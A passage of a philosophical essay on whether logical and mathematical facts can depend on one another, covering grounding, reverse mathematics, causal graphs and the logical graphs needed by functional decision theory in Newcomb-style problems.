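# Can one mathematical fact depend on another? Grounding, explanation and the direction of arrows in logical graphs

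## Why implication does not put necessary truths in order

A necessary truth is one that could not have been false. For example, 7 is necessarily prime because nobody can describe a coherent situation in which it has a divisor other than 1 and itself. A contingent truth, such as that a particular match is in a particular drawer, could have been false. Philosophers often explain the difference using possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been. Necessary truths hold in all possible worlds, while contingent truths hold in only some. On the usual view, every truth of logic and mathematics is necessary. So is every truth about what a given program or function outputs on a given input, since the output follows from the definition. We will call all of these truths logical facts.

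People who work with logical facts talk as if some of them hold because of others. For example, they say that 91 is not prime because 7 × 13 = 91, and that a set exists because its members do. These uses of "because" seem to run only one way. It would be odd to say that 7 × 13 = 91 because 91 is not prime. If this talk is accurate, dependence among logical facts can be asymmetric, meaning that one fact depends on another but not the reverse. Philosophers have proposed several relations that "because" might express here, and some decision theorists want to draw the dependence as arrows in a graph. Necessity and implication, the obvious candidates, do not give those arrows a direction.

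### Necessity and supervenience

One fact necessitates another when every possible world containing the first also contains the second. This relation can have a direction between contingent facts. For example, Ann's owning a red bicycle necessitates her owning a bicycle, but she could own a bicycle that isn't red. The relation has no direction between necessary truths, because they hold in every world. "7 is prime" and "there are infinitely many primes" therefore necessitate each other, as do any two logical facts, even if their subjects are unrelated.

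Any fact necessitates every logical fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Metaphysical Grounding* illustrates this with Plato's claim that an act is lovable by the gods in virtue of being pious. Necessarily, if something is pious, then the gods can love it. It is also necessary that if something is pious, then 2 + 3 = 5, but Plato presumably did not think that 2 + 3 = 5 in virtue of something being pious.

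Supervenience is closely related to necessitation. One class of facts supervenes on another when no two worlds differ in the first without also differing in the second. If a painting could not be more beautiful without some change in the paint, then its beauty supervenes on the paint. Sider (2020), in *Ground grounded*, argues that supervenience is inadequate for connecting higher levels of reality to lower ones, partly because mathematical truths "supervene on any facts whatsoever". Arithmetic supervenes on the weather, for example, because no two worlds differ in arithmetic at all, yet it does not depend on the weather. Supervenience is also not an asymmetric relation, but the relation that connects the levels must be asymmetric.

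Socrates, a contingent being, exists in exactly the same possible worlds as {Socrates}, the set whose only member is Socrates. Many philosophers still judge that the set exists because the man does, and not the other way round. If they are right, "because" marks a distinction that we cannot draw by comparing possible worlds. Grounding, a non-causal determination of one fact by others, is the best-known attempt to describe that distinction. A reader who does not share the judgement about sets has no reason yet to believe in the distinction, and could reply that the test is fine and the intuition is wrong, because when two facts hold in the same worlds there is perhaps nothing more to say about which comes first.

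### Deduction in both directions

Mathematicians prove theorems from axioms and do not prove the axioms from anything. This order makes logical implication look like a better guide to which truths depend on which, but it partly reflects mathematicians' choices, since they have some freedom in deciding which truths to call axioms.

Given Euclid's other postulates, the parallel postulate and the Pythagorean theorem imply each other. The standard proof of the theorem uses the postulate, but a geometer can also assume the theorem and prove the postulate from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reverse Mathematics* (2024) calls a proof from a theorem back to an axiom a "reversal". A geometry book could therefore start from the Pythagorean theorem, derive the parallel postulate later, and contain the same truths. In set theory, the axiom of choice and Zermelo's well-ordering theorem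 also imply each other, given the remaining axioms. Richard Dedekind gave a similar pair of proofs for the real numbers in 1872, when he derived theorems about limits from a principle that the number line has no gaps, and then derived the principle from the theorems.

If a theory proves both A and B, it also proves that each implies the other, because a conditional with a true consequent is true. Ordinary mathematics proves both Fermat's last theorem and 2 + 3 = 5, so the two are equivalent in this sense, but the equivalence is uninformative. An equivalence is informative only over a base theory too weak to settle either statement by itself. Hilbert's axioms for geometry without the parallel postulate are too weak to settle that postulate, since they have models in which it is true and models in which it is false.

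Reverse mathematics is the systematic version of this exercise. Its aim is to find which axioms about the existence of sets a given theorem needs. Harvey Friedman began it in the mid-1970s, and *Subsystems of Second Order Arithmetic* (Simpson 2006) is the standard treatment. The usual base theory, RCA₀, contains elementary arithmetic, a restricted form of induction and an axiom that supplies only computable sets of whole numbers, those whose membership an algorithm could decide given the sets already available.

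One of Simpson's examples pairs a theorem from a first course in analysis with an axiom about sets. The Bolzano–Weierstrass theorem states that every bounded sequence of real numbers has a convergent subsequence. For example, any infinite sequence of numbers between 0 and 1 has an infinite subsequence that closes in on a single value. The axiom, arithmetical comprehension, states that if a condition on whole numbers can be expressed by quantifying over whole numbers and not over sets, then the set of numbers meeting it exists. "Program number n eventually halts" is such a condition, because it means that there is a number of steps after which program n stops. No algorithm decides which programs halt, so the base theory does not guarantee that the set of halting programs exists, but arithmetical comprehension does.

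The textbook argument derives the theorem from the axiom. We cut the interval from 0 to 1 in half, keep a half that contains infinitely many terms of the sequence, and repeat the process on that half. The chosen pieces shrink to a point, and picking a term from each piece, always later in the sequence than the one before, gives the convergent subsequence. Each cut requires knowing whether a piece contains infinitely many terms. No algorithm can decide this in general, but the question is about whole numbers (for every position in the sequence, is there a later term in this piece?), so arithmetical comprehension supplies the set of answers.

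The other, more surprising direction assumes the Bolzano–Weierstrass theorem and aims to derive the existence of the set of halting programs. We give program n the weight 2⁻ⁿ, so program 0 has weight 1, program 1 has weight 1/2, and so on. At stage k, we run each program numbered below k for fewer than k steps and let cₖ be the total weight of those that have halted. A computer could print these totals one after another, so the base theory guarantees that the sequence exists. The totals never decrease and never exceed 2. By the theorem, some subsequence converges to a limit c, and since the totals never decrease, the whole sequence also converges to c.

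We can use the limit c to work out which programs halt. Suppose that c is 1.375 and that at some stage the total has reached 1.25, which is 1 + ¼. Programs 0 and 2 have halted. The terms still to come add up to 0.125, so program 1, which would add 0.5, will never halt. In general, program n halts if and only if it has already halted at every stage k for which c − cₖ is less than 2⁻ⁿ. This restates halting, originally defined as having halted at some stage, as a condition on every stage. When a condition can be written in both forms, an axiom of the base theory guarantees that the corresponding set exists. Simpson gives the argument for any condition of the form "there is a number such that ...", and repeating the step yields the rest of arithmetical comprehension.

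The same sequence shows why the equivalence is not worthless. In a model whose only sets are the computable ones, every axiom of the base theory holds and the sequence of totals exists, but its limit does not, because anyone who had the limit could use it to decide which programs halt. So the base theory alone cannot prove the Bolzano–Weierstrass theorem.

Both proofs are valid, but neither shows whether the theorem holds because the sets exist or the sets exist because bounded sequences have convergent subsequences. Over the same base theory, arithmetical comprehension is also equivalent to the statement that every countable vector space has a basis, and to König's lemma, which states that every infinite tree with finitely many branches at each node has an infinite path. Any of these statements could serve as the axiom, with the others as theorems.

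Some implications in reverse mathematics run only one way. Arithmetical comprehension implies weak König's lemma (König's lemma restricted to trees built from sequences of 0s and 1s), but weak König's lemma does not imply arithmetical comprehension. This is an asymmetry of logical strength, which is a poor guide to dependence. "A and B" is stronger than "A", so if stronger truths came first, A would hold because A and B both hold, which is backwards on almost anyone's view. A rule that weaker truths come first fails too, because "A or B" is weaker than "A" but seems to hold because A does. The asymmetry also varies with the base theory. If arithmetical comprehension is added to the base, both principles become provable and are therefore equivalent.

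### The older intuition

Simpson opens the discussion of reverse mathematics with a remark of Aristotle's: "Reciprocation of premisses and conclusion is more frequent in mathematics" than in dialectical argument. Aristotle knew, then, that mathematical deductions often run both ways, but he still distinguished between the two directions. The *Posterior Analytics* separates demonstrations "of the fact" from demonstrations "of the reasoned fact". Both are valid, but in the second kind the premises are also prior to the conclusion and explain it. For example, the nearness of the planets explains why they do not twinkle. If whatever does not twinkle is near, one can also infer from the lack of twinkling that the planets are near, but this argument does not explain why they are near.

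The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mathematical Explanation* (2008) recounts an ancient dispute over whether mathematics contains demonstrations of the reasoned fact. Proclus, who wrote a commentary on the first book of Euclid's *Elements*, reports that many people thought asking "Why?" was not part of geometry. He himself thought that some of Euclid's proofs give the reason and others do not. He counted the proof of Proposition I.32, that the angles of a triangle add up to two right angles, among those that do not. Euclid extends one side of the triangle, shows that the exterior angle equals the sum of the two opposite interior angles, and adds the remaining interior angle to make a straight line. Proclus objected that the triangle has the same angle sum even when no side is extended, so the exterior angle is a sign of the result and cannot be its cause. He made a similar complaint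 about every proof by contradiction.

The rediscovery of Proclus in the Renaissance set off a long dispute. On a traditional view, mathematics owed its certainty to its use of causal demonstrations, which Aristotle ranked as the best kind. Alessandro Piccolomini attacked this view in 1547, arguing that mathematical demonstrations are not causal. Pereyra and Gassendi agreed and cited proofs from Euclid as evidence. Clavius and Barrow replied that those proofs were causal. Neither side doubted that Euclid's proofs were valid, but they could not agree on which ones gave reasons. This is some evidence that the intuition, however durable, is not enough by itself to settle particular cases.

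In the nineteenth century, Bernard Bolzano tried to turn the intuition into a theory. He began with a relation of deducibility (*Ableitbarkeit*), which depends on which ideas in the propositions are treated as variable. Conclusions are deducible from premises if every substitution for those ideas that makes all the premises true also makes all the conclusions true, and at least one substitution makes them all true. Deducibility can be mutual, and Bolzano called this equivalence, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bolzano's Logic*. For example, "A is larger than B" and "B is smaller than A" are deducible from each other when A and B are the variable ideas.

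Bolzano therefore added a second relation, *Abfolge*, which holds between a ground and the consequence whose truth it explains. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Bolzano* describes how this relation is supposed to order truths. Every truth that is not primitive has exactly one tree of grounds beneath it, ending in axioms. A complete ground is never more complex than its complete consequence, where complexity is the number of distinct primitive concepts in the propositions. Since Bolzano took the number of primitive concepts to be finite, the descent has to stop.

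Bolzano's theory is much more definite than anything in Proclus, but its rule about complexity only forbids a ground more complex than its consequence. It doesn't settle which comes first when two truths are equally complex. The claim that each truth has only one tree is an assumption, and the encyclopedia calls it "in many ways antiquated". Betti (2010), in *Explanation in Metaphysics and Bolzano's Theory of Ground and Consequence*, argues that Bolzano was systematising the technical notion of an explanatory proof within an axiomatic science, not the ordinary word "because". On that reading, we cannot simply take Bolzano's order as an account of what people mean when they say that 91 is composite because 7 × 13 = 91. In mathematics, Bolzano's wish to rebuild analysis using only explanatory proofs led to a proof of the intermediate value theorem that made no appeal to geometry.

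### Arrows and interventions

There is a well-developed way to write down what depends on what in a physical system. The version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses variables, equations and a graph. The example of a small fire shows how they fit together.

Suppose that a dry patch of forest burns if someone drops a lit match there or if lightning strikes it, and otherwise does not burn. Let Match, Lightning and Fire be variables that take the value 1 for yes and 0 for no. One equation covers the fire:

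Fire = max(Match, Lightning)

Match and Lightning have no equations of their own. They are the roots of the model, and their values come from outside it. Oxygen matters too, but the model leaves it out and treats it as present throughout. To draw the graph, put an arrow from each variable on the right of an equation to the variable on the left:

Match → Fire ← Lightning

Match and Lightning are upstream of Fire. The graph is acyclic, meaning that no path along the arrows leads from a variable back to itself. Variables and equations of this kind make up a structural equation model.

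The model is causal because of how it treats interventions. Intervening on a variable means replacing its equation with a fixed value, leaving every other equation alone, and recomputing the variables downstream. Suppose a ranger burns the patch with a flare, regardless of the weather or who has been smoking. The model represents this as do(Fire = 1), which replaces the equation for Fire with "Fire = 1". Match and Lightning keep their values.

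Learning that there is a fire is different from starting one. Suppose a dropped match and a lightning strike are independent and each has a probability of 0.1. The probability of fire is then 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.19. A hiker who sees smoke and knows nothing about a ranger should raise the probability of a dropped match from 0.1 to 0.1/0.19, about 0.53. The ranger who lit the flare should leave it at 0.1. Both know that Fire = 1, but this is evidence about the causes of fire only for the hiker, because the ranger's flare has cut the arrows leading into Fire. Intervening on a root does change the variables that depend on it. Under do(Match = 1), fire is certain and the probability of lightning stays at 0.1.

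Without the lightning, the equation is just Fire = Match. Algebraically, this is the same as Match = Fire, and either value can be worked out from the other. As structural equations, however, they belong to different models. In the first, setting the match changes the fire, but setting the fire doesn't change the match. In the second, the reverse is true. The direction of a causal arrow is therefore a further claim, not contained in the algebra, about what would stay the same if something overrode one of the variables. Similarly, the two proofs about convergent subsequences did not contain the direction of "because".

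People can check the further claim about matches and fires by starting fires in other ways and seeing whether dropped matches turn up. A person does not have to do the overriding. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, an intervention is an appropriately exogenous causal process with no essential connection to human action, so a meteorite could start the fire instead of a ranger. Where no suitable process is available, we can use David Lewis's device of a small miracle and imagine a world just like this one until the patch bursts into flame.

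Nothing like this is available for logical facts. The opening example suggests an arrow from "7 × 13 = 91" to "91 is not prime", but nothing can change the product and leave the rest of arithmetic in place, and the product is the same in every possible world, even one with miracles. Yet some decision theories need arrows of this kind. In functional decision theory, for instance, an agent asks what would follow if its decision function produced a particular output, and what a function outputs is a logical fact.

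A logical graph, meaning a directed graph whose nodes are such facts, therefore needs two things. First, it needs a relation between logical facts that has a direction, which necessity, supervenience and two-way provability do not supply. Second, that direction must be the kind the arrows in the fire graph have, which determines which facts change and which stay the same when one of them takes a different value. Meeting the first requirement does not guarantee meeting the second. Someone can be right that 91 is composite because 7 × 13 = 91 and still not know whether 13 × 7 would also equal 92 if 7 × 13 were set to 92.

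## What a decision procedure needs from arrows between logical facts

The decision theories that use logical graphs grew out of Newcomb's problem, a puzzle that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box A, which contains $1,000, and an opaque box B, which contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take both boxes or only box B. A predictor has already guessed what the agent will do, and she put the million in box B if and only if she expected the agent to take only box B. Her past guesses were right 99% of the time. Nothing the agent does now will change what is in box B.

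In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) use the problem to compare three theories. In all three, the agent chooses the option with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Value is measured in dollars here. The theories differ over which probabilities to use for an option that the agent may never take.

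### Three sums for two boxes

In evidential decision theory (EDT), the agent treats her own choice as evidence and asks how likely the million is given that choice. The predictor probably foresaw what she would do, so box B is probably full if she takes one box and empty if she takes both.

One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000

Two boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

She takes one box and usually leaves with a million.

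In causal decision theory (CDT), the agent intervenes on her act, as the ranger with the flare intervened on the fire. No arrow leads from the act to the contents of box B, so the probability p that the box is full is the same under both options. Taking one box is worth p × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth $1,000 more whatever p is, so she takes both. A competent predictor can follow this argument too, so box B is usually empty and the agent usually leaves with $1,000.

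Functional decision theory (FDT) also uses an intervention, but at a different point. Yudkowsky and Soares regard a choice as the output of a fixed mathematical function, which takes the agent's beliefs and goals and returns an action. What that function returns on a given input is a logical fact. The agent's body carries the output out, and the predictor, who has an accurate model of the agent, has in effect worked out the same output in advance. The graph therefore has two paths to the payoff:

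Decision function → Act → Payoff

Decision function → Prediction → Box B → Payoff

A separate root node represents the predictor's errors and has a 1% chance of making the prediction wrong. Under do(Decision function = one box), the agent takes one box and box B is full with probability 0.99, so the expected payoff is $990,000. Under do(Decision function = two boxes), the probability that box B is full is 0.01, and the expected payoff is $11,000. The FDT agent therefore takes one box.

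The arrow from the decision function to the prediction produces this gap of $979,000. If we erase that arrow and keep everything else, the intervention still changes the act but does not affect the contents of box B. The probability of a full box is then again p under both options, and taking both boxes wins by $1,000.

The FDT and EDT sums are the same in this case, but Yudkowsky and Soares use the smoking lesion problem to show what the graph adds. In an imaginary world, smoking does not cause cancer, but a lesion causes both a love of smoking and, nearly always, a fatal cancer. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and escaping cancer is worth $1,000,000. The probabilities from Newcomb's problem carry over if we read "smokes" for "takes both boxes" and "dies" for "box B is empty". The EDT agent therefore refrains from smoking, although refraining does not prevent cancer. The FDT agent smokes,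 because in her graph no arrow leads from her decision function to the cancer.

Yudkowsky and Soares call the smoking lesion problem badly confused, partly because it requires the agent not to know her own desires, and they recommend that philosophers drop it. In their cleaner case, an honest predictor writes to a homeowner who may have a million-dollar termite infestation. The predictor sends the letter only if exactly one of two things is true: there are no termites and the homeowner will pay the predictor $1,000 on reading it, or there are termites and the homeowner will not pay. Given that the letter has arrived, paying proves that the house has no termites, so the EDT agent pays. In the FDT agent's graph, her decision function is upstream of the letter but not of the termites. Paying would change which letters she gets but not whether she has termites, so she refuses.

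In Newcomb's problem, the arrow from the output of the agent's decision function to the prediction can also disappear without any change in the probabilities. Suppose the predictor looks only at where the agent was born, because 99% of people born in the north take one box, 99% of people born in the south take two, and equal numbers come from each. The predictor is still right 99% of the time, and EDT's calculations do not change. But where the agent was born does not depend on what her decision function returns, so an FDT agent should leave out the arrow and take both boxes. The arrow therefore has to be justified by how the predictor makes predictions rather than by how often they are right.

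### The equation and the operator it replaces

Yudkowsky and Soares define the theory with one equation:

FDT(P, G, x) = argmaxₐ E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

P is the agent's probability distribution, G is her graph, x is what she has observed and V is the value of the outcome. "Argmaxₐ" means "the action a that maximizes what follows". The CDT equation has do(Act = a) in place of the intervention on the function, and it conditions on x. In FDT, x only determines which node the agent intervenes on.

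The expression FDT(P, G, x) occurs on both sides, but this is not a vicious circle, because on the right it names a node in the agent's model. Yudkowsky and Soares mark this use by underlining. The agent needs a variable that represents her output, which she can have without knowing its value. A theorem that Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 shows how a program can contain an accurate description of itself.

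The graph G is an input to the equation, so the agent must already have it. Yudkowsky and Soares first give a version without a graph. It uses an operator called "true", which takes any logical sentence and returns the agent's probabilities for a scenario in which that sentence holds. The agent would apply it to the sentence "my decision function returns a". To illustrate the operator, they suppose that the twin prime conjecture, which states that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, is false. They then ask how probable the Riemann hypothesis is in that scenario. The hypothesis concerns the zeros of a function closely tied to the distribution of primes. They concede that "it's not clear how to define" such an operator, and use the graph instead.

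Both statements were open when they chose this example, but the Riemann hypothesis no longer is. Levent Alpöge released a proof on 20 November 2026 in Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified both the statement and the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The twin prime conjecture was still open in early September 2026, when OpenAI's GPT-6 proved that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by at most 186, as 新智元 reported in *张益唐孪生素数猜想，被GPT-6破新纪录！北大数学07级苏炜杰：很震撼* (2026).

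The proof makes the example harder. While both statements were open, a mathematician could treat the question as one of ordinary uncertainty and ask how learning that the conjecture was false should affect confidence in the hypothesis. For someone who has checked the proof, the operator has to determine whether a known theorem would still hold if the conjecture were false. If someone also proved the twin prime conjecture, adding its negation to the axioms would produce a contradiction, from which both the Riemann hypothesis and its negation follow. Conditioning on the negation would fail too, because the usual formula would divide by a probability of zero. So "true" cannot mean either "add the sentence and deduce" or "condition on the sentence".

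Yudkowsky and Soares think this difficulty is "technical rather than philosophical". They point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, and that an FDT agent only has to answer narrow questions, such as how a prediction would change if her function had a different output. The narrowness does help, but the comparison with mathematicians is weaker than it looks, because a mathematician working on an open conjecture does not know which side is impossible. The FDT agent in Newcomb's problem can be almost certain that she will take one box, and Yudkowsky and Soares still want her to suppose that her function returns "two boxes", which is closer to supposing that a known theorem is false.

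Replacing the operator with a graph makes the equation usable, but someone still has to supply the graph, which is the hard part. Judea Pearl, who developed the theory of interventions, explained how to discover causal structure from observation and experiment. Yudkowsky and Soares know of no comparable account for the dependence that FDT uses. They call finding one perhaps the largest open problem in the study of FDT, and they leave open whether Pearl's framework can accommodate such an account.

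Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation subjunctive dependence. Two calculators on opposite sides of the world that are both adding 6288 and 1048 will both show 7336, though neither affects the other. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the behaviour of both subjunctively depends on the function they compute. If both calculators also happen to be pink, their colours are not related in this way, since buying a green one instead would not have changed the colour of the other. Causal dependence counts as a special case, as when a scribe copies down what a calculator shows and would have written a different number if the calculator had shown one.

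This account explains the relation by example and with the phrase "would have", so readers must already understand the conditionals that the graph is supposed to supply. Yudkowsky and Soares also say that they posit a logical object for the calculators to depend on only to simplify the exposition, and that they are agnostic about what such objects are. If so, an arrow out of a logical node need not express a thesis about what makes mathematical truths true, but it still needs some justification.

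### From twins to logical graphs

The idea of intervening on an algorithm's output predates FDT. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) credits it to Yudkowsky's 2010 work on timeless decision theory and to the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn, who arrived at it independently. The paper also counts it as one of two ideas behind Wei Dai's updateless decision theory. The other is to choose a whole policy, a rule for responding to every possible observation, before taking any actual observation into account.

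Their main example is a Prisoner's Dilemma between two identical deterministic agents who cannot communicate. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. In the causal graph, the two actions are separate roots:

My action → My payoff ← Twin's action

Let p be the probability that the twin cooperates. A CDT agent calculates 2p for cooperating and 2p + 1 for defecting, so she defects. Her twin reasons in the same way, and each gets 1. To reach this result she has considered one of them cooperating while the other defects, which cannot happen. Soares and Fallenstein therefore add a node for the algorithm that both agents run:

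My action ← Algorithm's output → Twin's action

The payoff still depends on both actions. Setting the algorithm's output to "cooperate" changes both actions and yields a payoff of 2, while setting it to "defect" yields 1, so the agent cooperates.

The arrows in this graph all run from a logical fact to physical ones, and that direction is fairly easy to accept. A calculator shows 7336 because 6288 + 1048 = 7336, and nobody thinks the sum comes out that way because of the display. But the graph works only because the twins share an algorithm, and a predictor usually runs her own program. Her program's output is a second logical fact. For her prediction to change with the agent's output, the graph needs an arrow between the two logical facts, and we can't tell from the calculator example which way it should point.

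Soares and Fallenstein write that it is unclear how to encode logical relations in a graph or how a change should spread after an intervention. An agent would have to recognise her own algorithm even in a foreign programming language or in deliberately obscured code. She would also have to decide what happens to algorithms that merely correlate with hers or that contain an imperfect model of her. They also try a version that searches for proofs and needs no graph, but find that it has problems too. They ask which laws of logic would be broken, and what else would change, if a deterministic algorithm returned something other than what it does return, and they are not sure that the question is meaningful.

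### Mechanisms and experiments

*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) brought FDT and subjunctive dependence into a leading philosophy journal. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) is the most explicit later treatment of the graphs. A mechanised graph gives each ordinary variable an extra parent, its mechanism, which fixes how that variable responds to the others. The mechanism of a decision is the agent's decision rule. In Newcomb's problem, an arrow runs from the agent's rule to the mechanism of the prediction, because an accurate predictor responds to the kind of agent she faces. EDT conditions on the decision, CDT intervenes on it, and FDT intervenes on the rule.

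This way of drawing the problem shows that the $979,000 arrow need not be logical. The predictor studied the agent before filling the box, so a change in the agent's rule at that earlier time would physically have changed the prediction. MacDermott and colleagues find that an agent who reasons causally but chooses her rule in advance also takes one box. In the twin case, this agent still defects if "intervening on my rule" means changing only how her own copy of the source code compiles, because the twin's copy stays as it was. She cooperates if it means changing how that code compiles wherever it occurs, because both rules then change. MacDermott and colleagues call a graph for this second kind of intervention logical-causal, and draw an arrow in it from the agent's rule to the twin's.

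That arrow is awkward because the twins are identical. In a footnote, MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could imagine each rule causing the other, and explain that they model the world from a particular agent's point of view. The other twin, drawing the same situation, would reverse the arrow, so its direction seems to depend on who is deliberating, not on an order between the two facts. MacDermott and colleagues also sketch a variant of FDT in which the agent chooses an action instead of a rule, and suggest that a suitable graph would reverse the arrow between the rule and the decision.

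MacDermott and colleagues point to the lack of evidence for logical arrows. An EDT agent needs only to watch similar agents and record what they do and what they get. A CDT agent could, in principle, run a trial that randomly assigns actions to similar agents in a way the predictor cannot foresee. For FDT, nobody can yet say what observation or experiment would reveal the effects of a logical intervention. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that "something like a formal theory of logical causality would be needed". They also suggest an alternative that needs no logical arrows, an evidential agent who conditions on her rule rather than her act. This agent seems to differ from FDT only on problems, such as the smoking lesion, that philosophers suspect are ill-defined. If that is right, logical graphs matter less for practical choices than their defenders suppose, though whether such arrows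 exist remains an open question.

Not all formal work since then has pursued logical causality. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander, 2026) defines EDT and CDT with structural equation models and proposes a "personal decision theory", in which the agent maximises a subjective model of her own counterfactual utility. To compare theories, Sjölander imagines interventions that make a whole population follow one of them, for instance through education or public policy. A government could attempt such an intervention, but it could not make a given function return a different value on the same input.

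### Five requirements

The following list summarizes what a logical graph must provide if an agent is to base decisions on it. We drew the list from the problems above, and none of these authors gives it.

*Direction.* When two logical facts go together, the graph must place the right one upstream of the other. Suppose an arrow runs from the output of the predictor's program to the output of the agent's function. Intervening on the agent's function then cuts that arrow and leaves the prediction unchanged, so the agent should take both boxes. Knowing that the two outputs match, or that each implies the other, does not settle the arrow's direction.

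*Separability.* Setting one node must leave the equations for the other nodes unchanged. Imagine that the agent's function compares $990,000 with $11,000 and returns the option with the larger total. We could get the output "two boxes" by supposing that 11,000 is larger than 990,000, but that would also break the arithmetic that gives the payoffs further down the graph. An intervention is supposed to override the output and keep the arithmetic. This was easy to picture for the fire, because a flare can light the patch while the old equation still describes what matches do. For a function, someone has to explain what it means to keep every step of a calculation but change its result.

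The arrows must reach programs that differ from the agent's and predictors who make mistakes. A graph that connects only exact copies would handle the twins but few other cases. Yudkowsky and Soares cover mistakes by adding a root for the predictor's accuracy, but this assumes that she would be just as accurate if the agent's function returned something different. Her record can't establish that, because it covers only what agents have actually done. A predictor who simulates people can have the same record as one who relies on knowing where they were born.

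*Availability.* The agent must be able to find the graph G before she knows what she will choose, because G is an input to her decision function. If she could discover that a predictor's program agrees with hers only by running both programs to the end, she would have her own answer before she had the arrow that was supposed to help her reach it. A definition that only an ideal mathematician with unlimited time could use to draw the graph might still be philosophically interesting, but it would not give her a procedure.

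The reason for drawing an arrow must be independent of the verdict it leads to. Yudkowsky and Soares put an arrow into Newcomb's problem and leave the matching one out of the smoking lesion problem, and part of their argument for FDT is that its followers do well in both. They do have a reason for the difference that doesn't involve money, which is that the predictor models the agent's reasoning and the lesion does not. This settles the clear cases, but it helps much less when a predictor combines a rough model of the agent with statistics about people like her. Theorists will then be tempted to draw the arrow if they already favour taking one box, and to leave it out if they favour taking two.

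## How grounding orders logical and arithmetical truths

Philosophers have worked on the logic of grounding for about two decades, and Correia (2025) surveys the results in *The Logic of Grounding*. The logic has definite rules for identifying the truths that a compound truth, such as a conjunction or a generalisation, holds because of. Anyone who accepts these rules can draw arrows from those truths to the compound truth.

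### Full grounds, partial grounds and the rules

Korbmacher (2017) starts from two examples in *Axiomatic Theories of Partial Ground I*. The truth that 5 + 7 = 12 or 1 = 2 holds wholly in virtue of the truth that 5 + 7 = 12, so the second truth is a full ground of the first. The truth that 5 + 7 = 12 and 2 × 2 = 4 holds partly in virtue of each conjunct, so each is a partial ground, and the two together are a full ground. In general, a partial ground is a truth that forms a full ground, either alone or together with others.

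Kit Fine argued that we can define partial ground in terms of full ground in this way, but not vice versa. Suppose that A and B are both true. Then A and B are the partial grounds of both "A and B" and "A or B", but A alone fully grounds only "A or B". A graph with one arrow for each partial ground would therefore look the same for both. Similarly, the arrows in the fire graph did not show whether the fire needed both a match and lightning or only one of them, so the equation had to specify that.

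A ground is immediate if no other truth stands between it and what it grounds. A and B immediately ground "A and B". If C is also true, A grounds "(A and B) and C", but only mediately, through "A and B".

On the standard view, grounding is irreflexive (nothing grounds itself), asymmetric and transitive (if A grounds B and B grounds C, then A grounds C). These properties make it a strict partial order, which can leave some pairs unordered, as "is an ancestor of" leaves cousins unordered.

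The rules for logical words come largely from Fine (2012), in *Guide to Ground*:

"A and B": A and B together are a full ground.

"A or B": each true disjunct is a full ground by itself.

"Something is F": each true instance, such as "a is F", is a full ground by itself.

"Everything is F": all the instances together are the ground.

"Not A" cannot hold in virtue of A, so the rules treat a negation together with the main logical word of the sentence it negates. If A is false, "not A" grounds "not (A and B)". "Not (A or B)" is grounded by "not A" and "not B" together. The double negation "not not A" holds because A does.

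These rules can order truths that imply each other. "0 = 0" and "not not 0 = 0" are logically equivalent, but in Korbmacher's system the first provably grounds the second and is not grounded by it.

For "and", "or" and "not", the shape of a sentence is enough to determine its grounds. Genco (2025), in *A Direct Characterisation of Logical Grounds and a Decidability Proof*, gives a procedure for reading them off. Take "A and (B or C)", and draw it as a tree with "and" at the top, branching to A and to "B or C", which branches again to B and C. At each disjunction, keep one branch or both. Then cut across what remains, somewhere below the top, so that every path from top to bottom crosses the cut exactly once. The pieces at the cut are a full ground. Here the possible cuts give four:

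A with "B or C"

A with B

A with C

A with B and C

Negations require some extra bookkeeping, but every step has finitely many outcomes, so a computer can list all the grounds of any such formula. The list depends only on the formula's form, so if C is false, we still have to remove the cuts that contain it.

Genco's procedure does not cover "some" and "every", which make grounds harder to find. For example, the ground of "program 17 eventually halts" is the true statement of the form "program 17 halts after n steps", and in general we can find the right n only by running the program. An agent using this part of the graph could therefore know the rule for drawing an arrow without knowing which statement the arrow starts from.

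### A grounding tree

To apply the rules to the truth "2 + 3 = 5, and some number below 10 is prime", we first have to write it in the basic language of arithmetic, which has zero, "plus one", addition, multiplication, equality and the logical words. In that language, "x is below 10" becomes "for some number z, x + (z + 1) = 10". We can write "x is prime" as "x ≠ 1, and for all numbers y and z, y × z ≠ x or y = 1 or z = 1".

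The sentence "2 + 3 = 5, and some number below 10 is prime" is a conjunction, so its immediate grounds are its two conjuncts. None of the rules applies to the equation. The other conjunct is an existence claim, and any true instance grounds it. We will use the instance "7 is below 10, and 7 is prime".

This is another conjunction, and it holds because 7 is below 10 and because 7 is prime. "7 is below 10" is grounded in the equation 7 + (2 + 1) = 10. "7 is prime" has two immediate grounds, 7 ≠ 1 and the generalisation about all y and z. The generalisation holds because of its infinitely many instances, one for each pair of numbers.

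Each instance is a disjunction with at least one true disjunct. For y = 2 and z = 3, the true disjunct is 2 × 3 ≠ 7. For y = 1 and z = 7, the first disjunct, 1 × 7 ≠ 7, is false, and the instance holds because 1 = 1.

Part of the result looks like this:

2 + 3 = 5 → The whole sentence

7 + (2 + 1) = 10 → 7 is below 10 → 7 is below 10 and prime → Some number below 10 is prime → The whole sentence

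2 × 3 ≠ 7 → The instance for 2 and 3 → The generalisation about y and z → 7 is prime → 7 is below 10 and prime

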